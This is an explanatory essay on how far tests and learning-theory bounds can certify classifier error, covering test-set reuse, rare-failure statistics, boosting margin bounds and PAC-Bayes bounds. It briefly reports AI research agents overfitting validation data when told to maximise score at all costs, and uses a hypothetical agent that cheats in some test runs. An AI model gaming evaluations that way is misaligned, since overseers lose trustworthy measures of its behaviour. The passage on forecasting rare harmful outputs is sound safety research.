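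Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give AI research agents even less feedback, a single bit showing whether the latest model beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the seventh improved model's measured error is within 4.7 points of its true error. With 10,000 examples, the same formula would give 3.3 points. Across eight data sets, agents given one bit of feedback produced models at least as good as agents given full scores did.

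### How much harm reuse does in practice

Researchers have disagreed about how often reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues wrote in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that Kaggle's final results frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public test set. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues later compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) recounts. Blum and Hardt had also seen little of it in the one competition they examined, which had 1,785 valid submissions.

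Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, far more than the 1.2 points that Hoeffding's inequality allows for chance. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that a shift in the images explains most of the drop, rather than overuse of the old test sets. The ranking of models hardly changed, which is good news for anyone comparing models but less helpful to a hospital that needs to know how many errors to expect.

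Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect of reusing a test set. They trained 36,000 image and text models and chose among 30 random settings using scores on either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by as much as 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with far fewer examples. The top-ranked model was the same either way on all five benchmarks.

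Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason for such mild results is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Another possible reason, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful strategies are usually short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room to memorise a test set. In their experiments, instructions of only 32 tokens (word fragments) were usually enough for a fresh agent to match the original agent's results. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score on it at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

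Reusing a test set may be riskier when a benchmark tracks several criteria, as a malware company does with misses, false alarms and speed. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling, because there are more ways to be "best" and so many more submissions earn feedback. They attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. When only new records in the overall score earned feedback, the gap between scores on the reused and fresh data reached about 4 points on average in the worst tenth of trials. The gap was about 8 points when the attacker also saw the results of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion. Two-label problems like the company's are also more prone to overfitting from reuse than problems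 with many labels, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

A buyer often can't tell how many versions a vendor tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranked language models by users' votes, let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The hospital should ask the company how many classifiers it tested on its 10,000 files and whether the engineers saw the scores. A better option is for the hospital to label some files of its own, never show them to the vendor, and test only the final classifier on them.

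### Counting scenarios instead of runs

The sample size in the formulas is the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of rows in a results table. If the company's malicious files belong to 100 families of related programs, a classifier may catch or miss whole families. For a claim about new families, the test should use families absent from training, and the sample size is the number of those families.

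The same issue arises in tests of AI agents, which often repeat a few scenarios many times. An agent might run equally often in each of 25 scenarios and cheat in 0.8% of all runs. It could get this figure by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. More runs of these 25 scenarios would make the estimate for them more precise, but would reveal little about how often the agent cheats in other scenarios.

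Suppose an agent completes 25 scenarios, drawn at random from everything it might face, without failing. An agent that fails in 11% of all scenarios would still pass all 25 about 5% of the time, because 0.89²⁵ is about 0.05. So the test can't rule out an 11% failure rate with 95% confidence. If the agent passed 400 runs of each scenario, someone who counted all 10,000 runs as independent would report an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If people picked the scenarios by hand, as they usually do, neither limit applies to the full range of scenarios the agent might face.

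### Failures too rare to count

For any failure rate p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. A fast classifier can process three billion files, but nobody could find the correct label for each one.

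Aviation engineers faced this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because any one critical system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours. Engineers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they tested one copy, and 114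 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. In one, engineers track how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extrapolate. For one program, the extrapolated failure rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

The other shortcut is redundancy, such as having three teams write the program separately and letting the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the estimate depends on independence, and confirming that joint failures are so rare takes as much testing as before. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if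 their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. The same would probably be true if the company combined its boosted stumps with a neural network trained on the same files, since a new kind of ransomware could fool both.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. If the person starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 such hours, the system has even odds of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure.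 Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system works, and that knowledge needs its own justification.

Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but there was now doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides which answers are correct. For the company, the oracle is its labels. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test can't show that the classifier errs on only one file in a million. They also wrote that how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do, and rejected the reading that their earlier paper had set a universal limit, often put at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

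### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A popular language model answers far more queries than anyone can test beforehand, so even very rare failures will probably happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests too small to contain them.

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and their method relies on this. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a pass or a fail, because two queries that both got safe answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred. For certain harmful outputs, a developer can calculate it from the model's internal word probabilities, without waiting for the output to appear.

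Next they look at how the risk from the riskiest query grows with the number of queries n. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that, for large n, −ln p should follow a power law in n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

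To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, designed to get instructions for making it. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was still about a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a trend to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

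A developer could use a forecast like this as a warning before release, but it depends on a trend seen in ten queries continuing. A bound from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on that assumption, because the inequality is a theorem about independent trials. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation for aircraft software, because a pattern that holds at moderate failure rates may not hold at very low ones. Jones and colleagues checked their extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, although they expect it to extend further. They also assumed that queries after release would resemble the test queries, and acknowledged that people trying to misuse a model may adapt.

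Later work tries to measure small probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examines individual queries and finds some that produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where simply sampling answers is infeasible, and proposes a way to score the estimates.

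One technique breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long and expensive answer, a tester can find the length that 10% of answers exceed, then concentrate on prompts whose answers exceed it and find the length that 10% of those exceed, and so on. Six such steps reach one prompt in a million with perhaps a few thousand samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses successive steps of this kind to estimate how often 12 language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The technique works because the tester can use answer length to tell which prompts are closer to the failure. A malware classifier's score can similarly help testers find files that the classifier nearly misses, but not malicious files that it confidently labels harmless.

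## Computing a guarantee for a boosted classifier from its training data

The company can already put a limit of 2.25% on its classifier's true error, based on 200 errors on 10,000 held-out files. It might still want a limit computed from the training files alone, because labelled data may be scarce. With only 300 samples of a rare kind of ransomware, for example, the company would want to train on all of them. If it holds out 150, it can't show a miss rate below about 2%, even if the classifier catches all 150.

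Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, note that researchers who have a provably tight training-data bound can also design a boosting algorithm to minimise it. A held-out test measures how often a classifier errs but doesn't explain the result. A theorem about training might explain why boosting works, and so when to expect it to fail.

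A theorem can explain why a method works without giving a good guarantee that it will. Theorems about boosting, for example, have explained its success much better than they have guaranteed it. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), learning theory shows that a simple set of rules is necessary and sufficient for a probabilistic guarantee of success on new data, but a method can succeed without any guarantee.

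### Counting the possible votes

The simplest approach is to extend the count of 51,200 stumps to votes of many stumps. Suppose the company stores each vote weight in 8 bits, which allows 256 values. Each round of boosting then picks one of 51,200 × 256 = 13,107,200 combinations of stump and weight, and T rounds can produce at most 13,107,200ᵀ different votes. The logarithm of that number is about 16.39T. Putting it into the formula for rules that make some training errors, with 10,000 files and 95% confidence, gives a largest possible gap between training error and true error of

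√((16.39T + 3.00) / 20,000).

| Rounds | Allowance above training error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 29 points |
| 461 | 61 points |
| 1,000 | 90 points |

This count is too high because the order in which the stumps were added doesn't affect the vote. Counting each collection of stumps once lowers the last figure to about 72 points, which is still useless because guessing by coin toss would be wrong on only 50% of files.

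This count also fails for standard boosting packages, which set their thresholds using the training files. The usual remedy is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It measures how rich a set of rules is by the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way.

The VC dimension of stumps on 100 features is at most 10, wherever the thresholds lie. Sorting 11 files by one feature leaves at most 10 places for a threshold between two files, and either side can be labelled malicious, so each feature gives at most 20 ways to split the files. The 100 features therefore give at most 2,000 splits, and the two labellings that put all 11 files in the same class bring the total to 2,002. But 11 files have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible labellings, so stumps cannot produce all of them.

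Freund and Schapire's bound for AdaBoost uses the VC dimension d. In the form that Martinez and Gray give, the allowance grows like √(Td/n), multiplied by an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the company's allowance is about 32 points at 100 rounds and 100 points at 1,000, which is close to the allowance from counting.

Each extra round adds to the allowance in both bounds, so a company guided by them would stop training as soon as its classifier fitted the training files. Freund and Schapire had warned that stopping then might be too soon.

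### The letter-recognition experiment

In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) kept boosting after the training error reached zero. They used a standard data set for recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, and boosted full decision trees instead of stumps. A single tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. After five rounds of AdaBoost, the trees' combined vote made no errors on the training data and misclassified 8.4% of the test examples. After 1,000 rounds, the classifier contained more than two million decision-tree nodes, and the test error had fallen to 3.1%.

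For comparison, bagging with 1,000 trees reached 6.6%. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote.

The five-tree vote made almost three times as many errors on new data as the 1,000-tree vote, although both fitted the training data equally well. By the counting argument, the five-tree vote should have been the safer choice because it was far simpler. Earlier experiments on other data had shown the same pattern.

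A bound is an upper limit, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. It does show that the number of rounds is a poor guide to error on new data, at least when the labels are clean. With noisy labels, extra rounds can increase that error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports tests on several data sets with 20% of the labels flipped. On one, wdbc, the test error rose from a minimum of 10.1% to 14.4% by the end of training, and on another, biopsy, from 9.3% to 16.5%. Without the added noise, test error on both fell as boosting went on. The company's labels may be noisy too, so extra rounds could hurt its classifier.

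### Margins

Schapire and colleagues proposed that training error is too crude a measure because it only counts whether each training example falls on the correct side. They looked at how decisive the vote was, which they measured by the margin. With the vote weights rescaled to add up to 1, an example's margin is the total weight of the classifiers that get it right minus the total weight of those that get it wrong. It ranges from −1, when every classifier is wrong, to 1, when every classifier is right, and is positive when the weighted vote is right.

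In the earlier example with ten files, three stumps had vote weights of 0.42, 0.65 and 0.92. Their weighted vote classified every file correctly, but the margins differed a great deal from file to file.

| Files | Stump that is wrong | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | first | 0.58 |
| 4, 5, 6 | second | 0.35 |
| 7, 8, 9 | third | 0.08 |
| 10 | none | 1.00 |

In the letter experiment, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100 rounds. The training error was zero throughout, but the vote became more decisive on the examples where it had been close.

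AdaBoost tends to have this effect because it gives the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins, even after all the margins are positive. Schapire and colleagues proved that if every weak classifier has an edge above some level, the share of training examples with margins below that level shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For the company's 10,000 files and an edge of 0.1, their formula guarantees that every margin is above 0.05 after 897 rounds.

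They then proved a bound on true error that uses margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote of classifiers from a finite set H satisfies, for every margin level θ above zero,

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + c √((ln n × ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the data. The number of rounds T does not appear. The bound also covers votes that come from bagging or any other method, and the company can choose θ after looking at its margins.

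### Why the number of rounds drops out

The proof replaces the full vote with a vote among N stumps drawn from it at random, with replacement. Each draw picks a stump with probability equal to its share of the vote weight, and each drawn stump gets one equal vote.

If a file has a margin of at least 0.1, at least 55% of the full vote goes to the correct label, and a large enough poll will nearly always pick the same label. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the margin in a poll of N stumps is more than θ/2 below the file's true margin is at most exp(−Nθ²/8). For θ = 0.1 and a poll of 3,850 stumps, this bound is about 0.8%.

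There are at most |H|ᴺ possible polls, so the counting argument applies to them with N in place of T. It limits the gap between a poll's performance on training files and on new files. The full vote nearly always agrees with its polls where it is decisive, so the limit also applies to the full vote, with a small correction.

The size of the poll depends on how close the vote is and not on how many stumps it contains, just as a pollster needs a larger sample for a close election but not for a larger country. In the proof, a vote of a million stumps with large margins is therefore almost as simple as a vote of a few thousand.

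This also helps explain the letter experiment. The vote gained many trees between round 5 and round 1,000, but by the end a smaller poll of the trees was enough to reproduce its decisions.

### What the bound comes to for the file classifier

A margin of 0.1 is a reasonable figure for the company's classifier. If every weighting of the files leaves some stump with an edge of at least 0.1, then some vote gives every training file a margin of at least 0.2. But Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2007) proved in *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function* that AdaBoost can end up with little more than half of the largest possible margin. When the edges of the stumps it chooses stay at 0.1, its smallest margin settles at about 0.10.

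If every training file has a margin above 0.1, the first term of the bound is zero. With the constant c set to 1 and 95% confidence, the second term is about 100 percentage points for 10,000 training files and 12 for a million. Using the explicit constants from the proof instead gives more than 100 points for 10,000 files and about 16 for a million.

The company therefore can't use this bound to support a safety claim. Its 10,000 training files yield a limit of 100%, which holds for any classifier. Even a hundred times as many files would yield 16%, while the held-out test gave 2.25%. Setting c to 1 only gives an idea of the scale. Nobody has proved the theorem with that value, so a certificate based on it would give a hospital no guarantee.

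Schapire and colleagues called their bounds "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions" and said that the bounds begin to be meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. This largely removes the first reason for wanting such a bound, because a company with 300 ransomware samples is even further from a useful figure than one with 10,000 files.

### Testing the explanation

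A loose bound can still correctly explain why boosting does well. If large margins are the reason, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better.

Breiman tested the margin explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, an algorithm that works like AdaBoost but reduces each new vote weight by an amount that depends on the smallest margin so far. Over time, this makes the smallest margin as large as possible. He also proved a bound based on the smallest margin, in which the allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Arc-gv did produce larger smallest margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was usually higher. Breiman concluded that this explanation was wrong. He added that the bounds were "greater than one in all practical cases", so other causes could also affect test error.

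Seven years later Lev Reyzin and Robert Schapire found a flaw in the comparison. Breiman had boosted decision trees and fixed their number of end points to keep them equally complex. But arc-gv's trees were usually deeper, which means they make more tests before reaching an answer. The margin bound gets worse as the individual classifiers become more complex or the margins get smaller, so the extra complexity might have offset arc-gv's larger margins. When Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with stumps, which all have the same size, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but most of its other margins were smaller than AdaBoost's.

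That result suggests that the whole distribution of margins matters more than the minimum margin. One mislabelled file can determine the minimum, and an algorithm designed to raise it may lower the margins of thousands of other files.

Breiman had argued that the minimum margin must be what matters, because it gave the sharper bound. In *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, Gao and Zhou (2013) proved a still sharper bound based on the whole distribution of margins, and regarded this as a complete answer to his doubt. They also proved a bound that uses both the average margin and its spread, because the average alone does not determine the error rate. In one of their examples, three voting classifiers have the same average margin but error rates of one half, one third and zero.

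Rudin and colleagues used only AdaBoost instead of comparing different algorithms. They controlled the edge of the classifier chosen in each round to steer AdaBoost to several different margins on the same data set. Test error fell sharply as the margin rose. This experiment is better controlled than Breiman's comparison, though it covers only one data set.

Martinez and Gray took finished AdaBoost votes and recalculated the vote weights so that every training margin rose or stayed the same. They left the trees unchanged, so the difference in complexity that Reyzin and Schapire had found could not arise. On a data set of Australian credit applications, every margin increased, but the test error rose from 11.06% to 14.42%.

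This example is weaker than it looks because the test set contained only about 208 applications, so the difference comes to seven cases. Across 20 data sets, the results were mixed and most comparisons were ties. With votes of 750 small trees, AdaBoost did better on four data sets and the reweighted version on two. With 1,000 trees, the reweighted version did better on six and AdaBoost on one. Martinez and Gray argued that people had read too much into the theory, since lowering the upper limit on error doesn't guarantee that the error itself will fall. They did not claim to have refuted the theory.

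Margins explain why a classifier boosted for 1,000 rounds need not be worse than one boosted for five, which the number of rounds alone cannot explain. But margins don't determine the error, so an engineer who raises every margin still has to test the classifier.

### How good a margin bound can be

A better proof might give the company a useful number if the only trouble were that the 1998 proof was clumsy. Grønlund and colleagues were the first to show how much the 1998 result could be improved. They proved lower bounds showing that, for some sources of data, a vote with large training margins has a high error.

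The construction in the proof resembles a malware problem. Suppose that nearly all incoming files are of one common type, and the rest belong to about ln|H|/θ² rare types, each with only a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the training data. For the company's stumps and a margin of 0.1, that is about 1,084 rare types, which together make up about 1% of files. The classifier can have large margins on every training file, but on the rare types missing from the training data it does no better than chance and mislabels about half. Its true error is then about 0.5%, if we ignore the constants in the proof.

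These lower bounds came close to the best upper bound of the time, which was Gao and Zhou's. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, closed most of the remaining gap. They kept the polling argument but accounted more carefully for the cases in which a poll and the full vote disagree. When every training margin is above θ, their limit on true error is

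c × (ln(θ²n / ln|H|) × ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(e/δ) / n),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. It matches the lower bound, up to the constant, for almost all sizes of training set. For base classifiers with thresholds chosen from the data, where the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, had come within a very slowly growing factor of the best possible result.

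With c set to 1, Larsen and Schalburg's formula gives the company an error bound of 24% for 10,000 training files and 0.7% for a million. If 2% of the training files had margins below 0.1, perhaps because they were mislabeled, the full version would give a bound of about 3.8% for a million files.

"Tight" here means that no formula based only on the margins, the number of base classifiers and the number of training examples can be much better for every source of data. The company's own source may be far more favorable than the worst one, but a proof that uses this would need a further fact about the files, which the company would have to establish.

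### Whether AdaBoost makes the best use of its data

*Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (Larsen and Ritzert, 2022) establishes the lowest error that any boosting method can guarantee in the worst case from n examples, assuming the weak learner always achieves an edge of at least γ. For base classifiers of VC dimension d, this limit is proportional to d/(γ²n), plus a small term for the confidence level. The paper also gives a method that achieves it.

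*AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) proves that for some weak learners, AdaBoost needs more data than the best method by at least a logarithmic factor. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) establishes AdaBoost's worst-case rate up to constants, proving that the extra factor is ln(γ²n/d) if training runs for at least ln(n)/γ² rounds. The idea for the proof came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. For the company, with an edge γ of 0.1 and a VC dimension d of 10, the factor is about 2.3 at n = 10,000 files and 6.9 at a million.

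The remedy is to run AdaBoost several times on different parts of the data and let the resulting classifiers vote. Larsen and Ritzert's method would need about 1,500 runs for 10,000 files. Later methods needed fewer, and Høgsgaard and Larsen showed that three runs on separate samples are enough. However, this result only limits the error on average over possible training sets, while a hospital would want a limit that holds with high confidence for the one classifier it is buying.

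The VC dimension is a coarse measure, because a vote of simple classifiers can be far more flexible than the classifiers themselves. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) use a measure that depends on the edge: the largest number of items for which the base classifiers achieve that edge under every labelling and every weighting. They prove that this number determines how much data boosting needs, up to constants, and that bagging combined with AdaBoost comes close to the optimum.

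Stumps are less flexible than the older theory allowed. If the company's best stumps were right on only 51% of the weighted files, the general bound would put this number at about 25,000 and the new bound for stumps would put it at about 4,300, both without their constants. The data requirement falls in the same proportion.

All these results assume that the weak learner keeps its edge on every weighting of the files, which the company can't check. But the company can measure the margins of its finished classifier, so a margin bound is easier to apply than one based on the edge.

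### What the company could certify today

The table gives 95% confidence limits on the true error of a vote of 1,000 of the company's stumps, assuming every training file has a margin above 0.1. The row for counting uses the formula for rules without training errors, and assumes that rounding the vote's weights to 8 bits introduces no training errors.

| Bound | 10,000 files | 1 million files | 10 million files |
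| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | over 100% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Schapire and colleagues, with the proof's constants | over 100% | 16% | 5.6% |
| Gao and Zhou, with the proof's constants | 100% | 21% | 2.8% |
| Larsen and Schalburg, with the constant set to 1 (not a guarantee) | 24% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Gao and Zhou's bound shrinks faster than the 1998 bound as the number of files grows, but its larger constants mean it gives the lower limit only with several million files. Breiman's "sharper" bound would give 69% for a million files. Plain counting gives a lower limit than both margin bounds with known constants, because 1,000 stumps are fewer than the proof needs for its polls. Counting would lose its advantage over the 1998 bound at about 10,000 rounds.

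A future proof with small explicit constants could make the last row a real guarantee for large data sets, but the constants in current proofs are not small. Høgsgaard's argument, for example, multiplies the limit by ten and by a second, unspecified constant. Even if the second constant were 1, the limit for a margin of 0.1 would be about 9% with a million files and 400% with 10,000.

The company could not rely on any row if it switched to XGBoost, whose trees output numbers instead of votes. Theory for such methods is less developed. *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026), which studies a simpler method related to gradient boosting, describes the behaviour of boosting after a perfect fit as "less explored".

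To match the 2.25% it got from 10,000 held-out files, the company would need about 730,000 training files with the counting bound, and its classifier would have to fit all of them. With Gao and Zhou's bound, it would need more than 12 million.

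## Computing a guarantee for a neural network or language model

The training-data bounds for the company's boosted vote were too loose to use, and those for a neural network look much worse. A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. Suppose the company replaces its stumps with a small network of a million 16-bit weights. There are 2 to the power of 16 million such networks, so with 10,000 training files the counting formula allows a gap of about 2,355 percentage points between training error and true error.

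The VC dimension doesn't give a useful guarantee for neural networks, because it is usually at least as large as the number of weights. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The best known upper limits on the networks' VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million, yet every network misclassified fewer than 2% of new images.

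### Networks that fit random labels

Training can find networks complex enough to fit random labels, so we can't dismiss the huge number of possible networks by assuming that training finds only fairly simple ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on the CIFAR-10 images, once with the correct labels and once with every label random, changing nothing else. A network with 1.65 million weights fitted every training image both times. It classified 86% of new images correctly after training on the correct labels and 10% after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

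The random labels took only modestly longer to fit. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

This rules out explanations based on any bound that depends only on the set of possible networks and the number of training examples. Such a bound has the same value for both runs. With random labels, the gap between training error and true error was about 90 points, so the bound on that gap must be at least that large. It is therefore useless for the run with correct labels, where the gap was 14 points.

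Another common explanation was regularization, meaning additions to training that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. But when Zhang and colleagues switched all of it off, accuracy on new images fell only from 89% to 86%. The same network could still fit the random labels with the penalty on.

### Bounds that get worse with more data

Researchers then looked for bounds based on properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed several of these bounds for networks trained on growing sets of handwritten digits. When training adjusted the weights after every image, using ten times as many images reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but increased the bounds by a factor of nearly 5, because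 the weights moved further. The problem was less severe when each adjustment used a larger batch of images.

They traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique of proving that training error and true error are close for every rule in a set at once. The counting, VC and margin bounds for boosting all rely on it. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Each input has a few informative features and a very large number that are pure noise. Training adds an example to the weights if its label is positive and subtracts it if its label is negative.

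On a new example, the informative features add 4 to the total in the correct direction, and the noise adds almost nothing because it is unrelated to the noise in the training examples. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more in the correct direction, because the weights contain a copy of it. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the informative features still add 4, but the noise subtracts about 32, so the classifier gets all of these altered examples wrong.

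The reversed examples are just as likely a sample as the originals. A uniform bound must therefore allow for a classifier that has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in a typical sample, so the gap it allows between true error and sample error must be nearly 100 percentage points. Restricting the set to accurate classifiers that training might produce doesn't help, since this classifier is one of them. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units (intermediate values) that learned to separate two nested spheres.

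In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero produces a new classifier that is accurate and has a good bound, but the bound doesn't apply to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that the successful bounds for large networks might work in a similar way, by removing fine detail that hardly affects accuracy. Those bounds do generally apply to a modified network, whose weights have been compressed or had noise added to them.

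### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random choice of classifier. Before looking at the data, the company fixes a prior P, which is a probability distribution over classifiers. After training it picks another distribution, the posterior Q, and classifies each new file with a classifier drawn at random from Q. With confidence 1 − d, every possible Q satisfies

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/d)) / (2(n − 1))),

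where both errors are averages over draws from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If P is spread evenly over |H| classifiers and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln|H|, and the formula is almost the one for counting. But if Q is spread evenly over half of the classifiers, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69. A network can have millions of weights and still get a good bound if most of them can vary a lot without causing errors. The prior doesn't have to be a realistic guess for the bound to hold, although a poor one makes it looser.

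Dziugaite and Roy first trained networks in the usual way to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value, and adjusted the centres and widths of the curves to make the bound as low as possible. Their prior used bell curves centred on the random initial weights.

For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 and the noisy network's training error was 2.8%. The formula above would give a limit of about 24%, and the sharper version used in the paper gives 16.1%. The limits for six networks ranged from 16% to 22%, with 96.5% confidence. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the limit was vacuous, as it should be when the labels can't be predicted.

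*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls this result a milestone because it was the first non-vacuous bound computed for a deep network. The bound was still a poor substitute for testing, since held-out images gave an upper bound of about 3% on the same error. The guarantee covers only the noisy network, so a hospital that wanted it would have to install a classifier that made almost twice as many test errors as the original.

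### Compression bounds

Trained networks often compress to a small fraction of their original size. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used this to derive a generalization bound based on the compressed size.

Suppose that a model has a description K bits long, in a code that was fixed before anyone saw the data. Give each K-bit description a share 2⁻ᴷ of the tolerated failure probability d. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most d. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share gives

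allowance = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)).

For a million documents, 95% confidence and an allowance of 10 percentage points, K ln 2 + 3 can be at most 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.1² = 20,000, which limits K to about 29,000 bits. The whole model must therefore fit in about 3.6 kilobytes, the size of roughly 600 words of plain text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, takes up about 2 billion bits.

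| Independent examples | Largest model for a 10-point allowance |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 284 bits |
| 1 million | about 29,000 bits |
| 1 trillion | about 29 billion bits |

### What the bounds for language models cover

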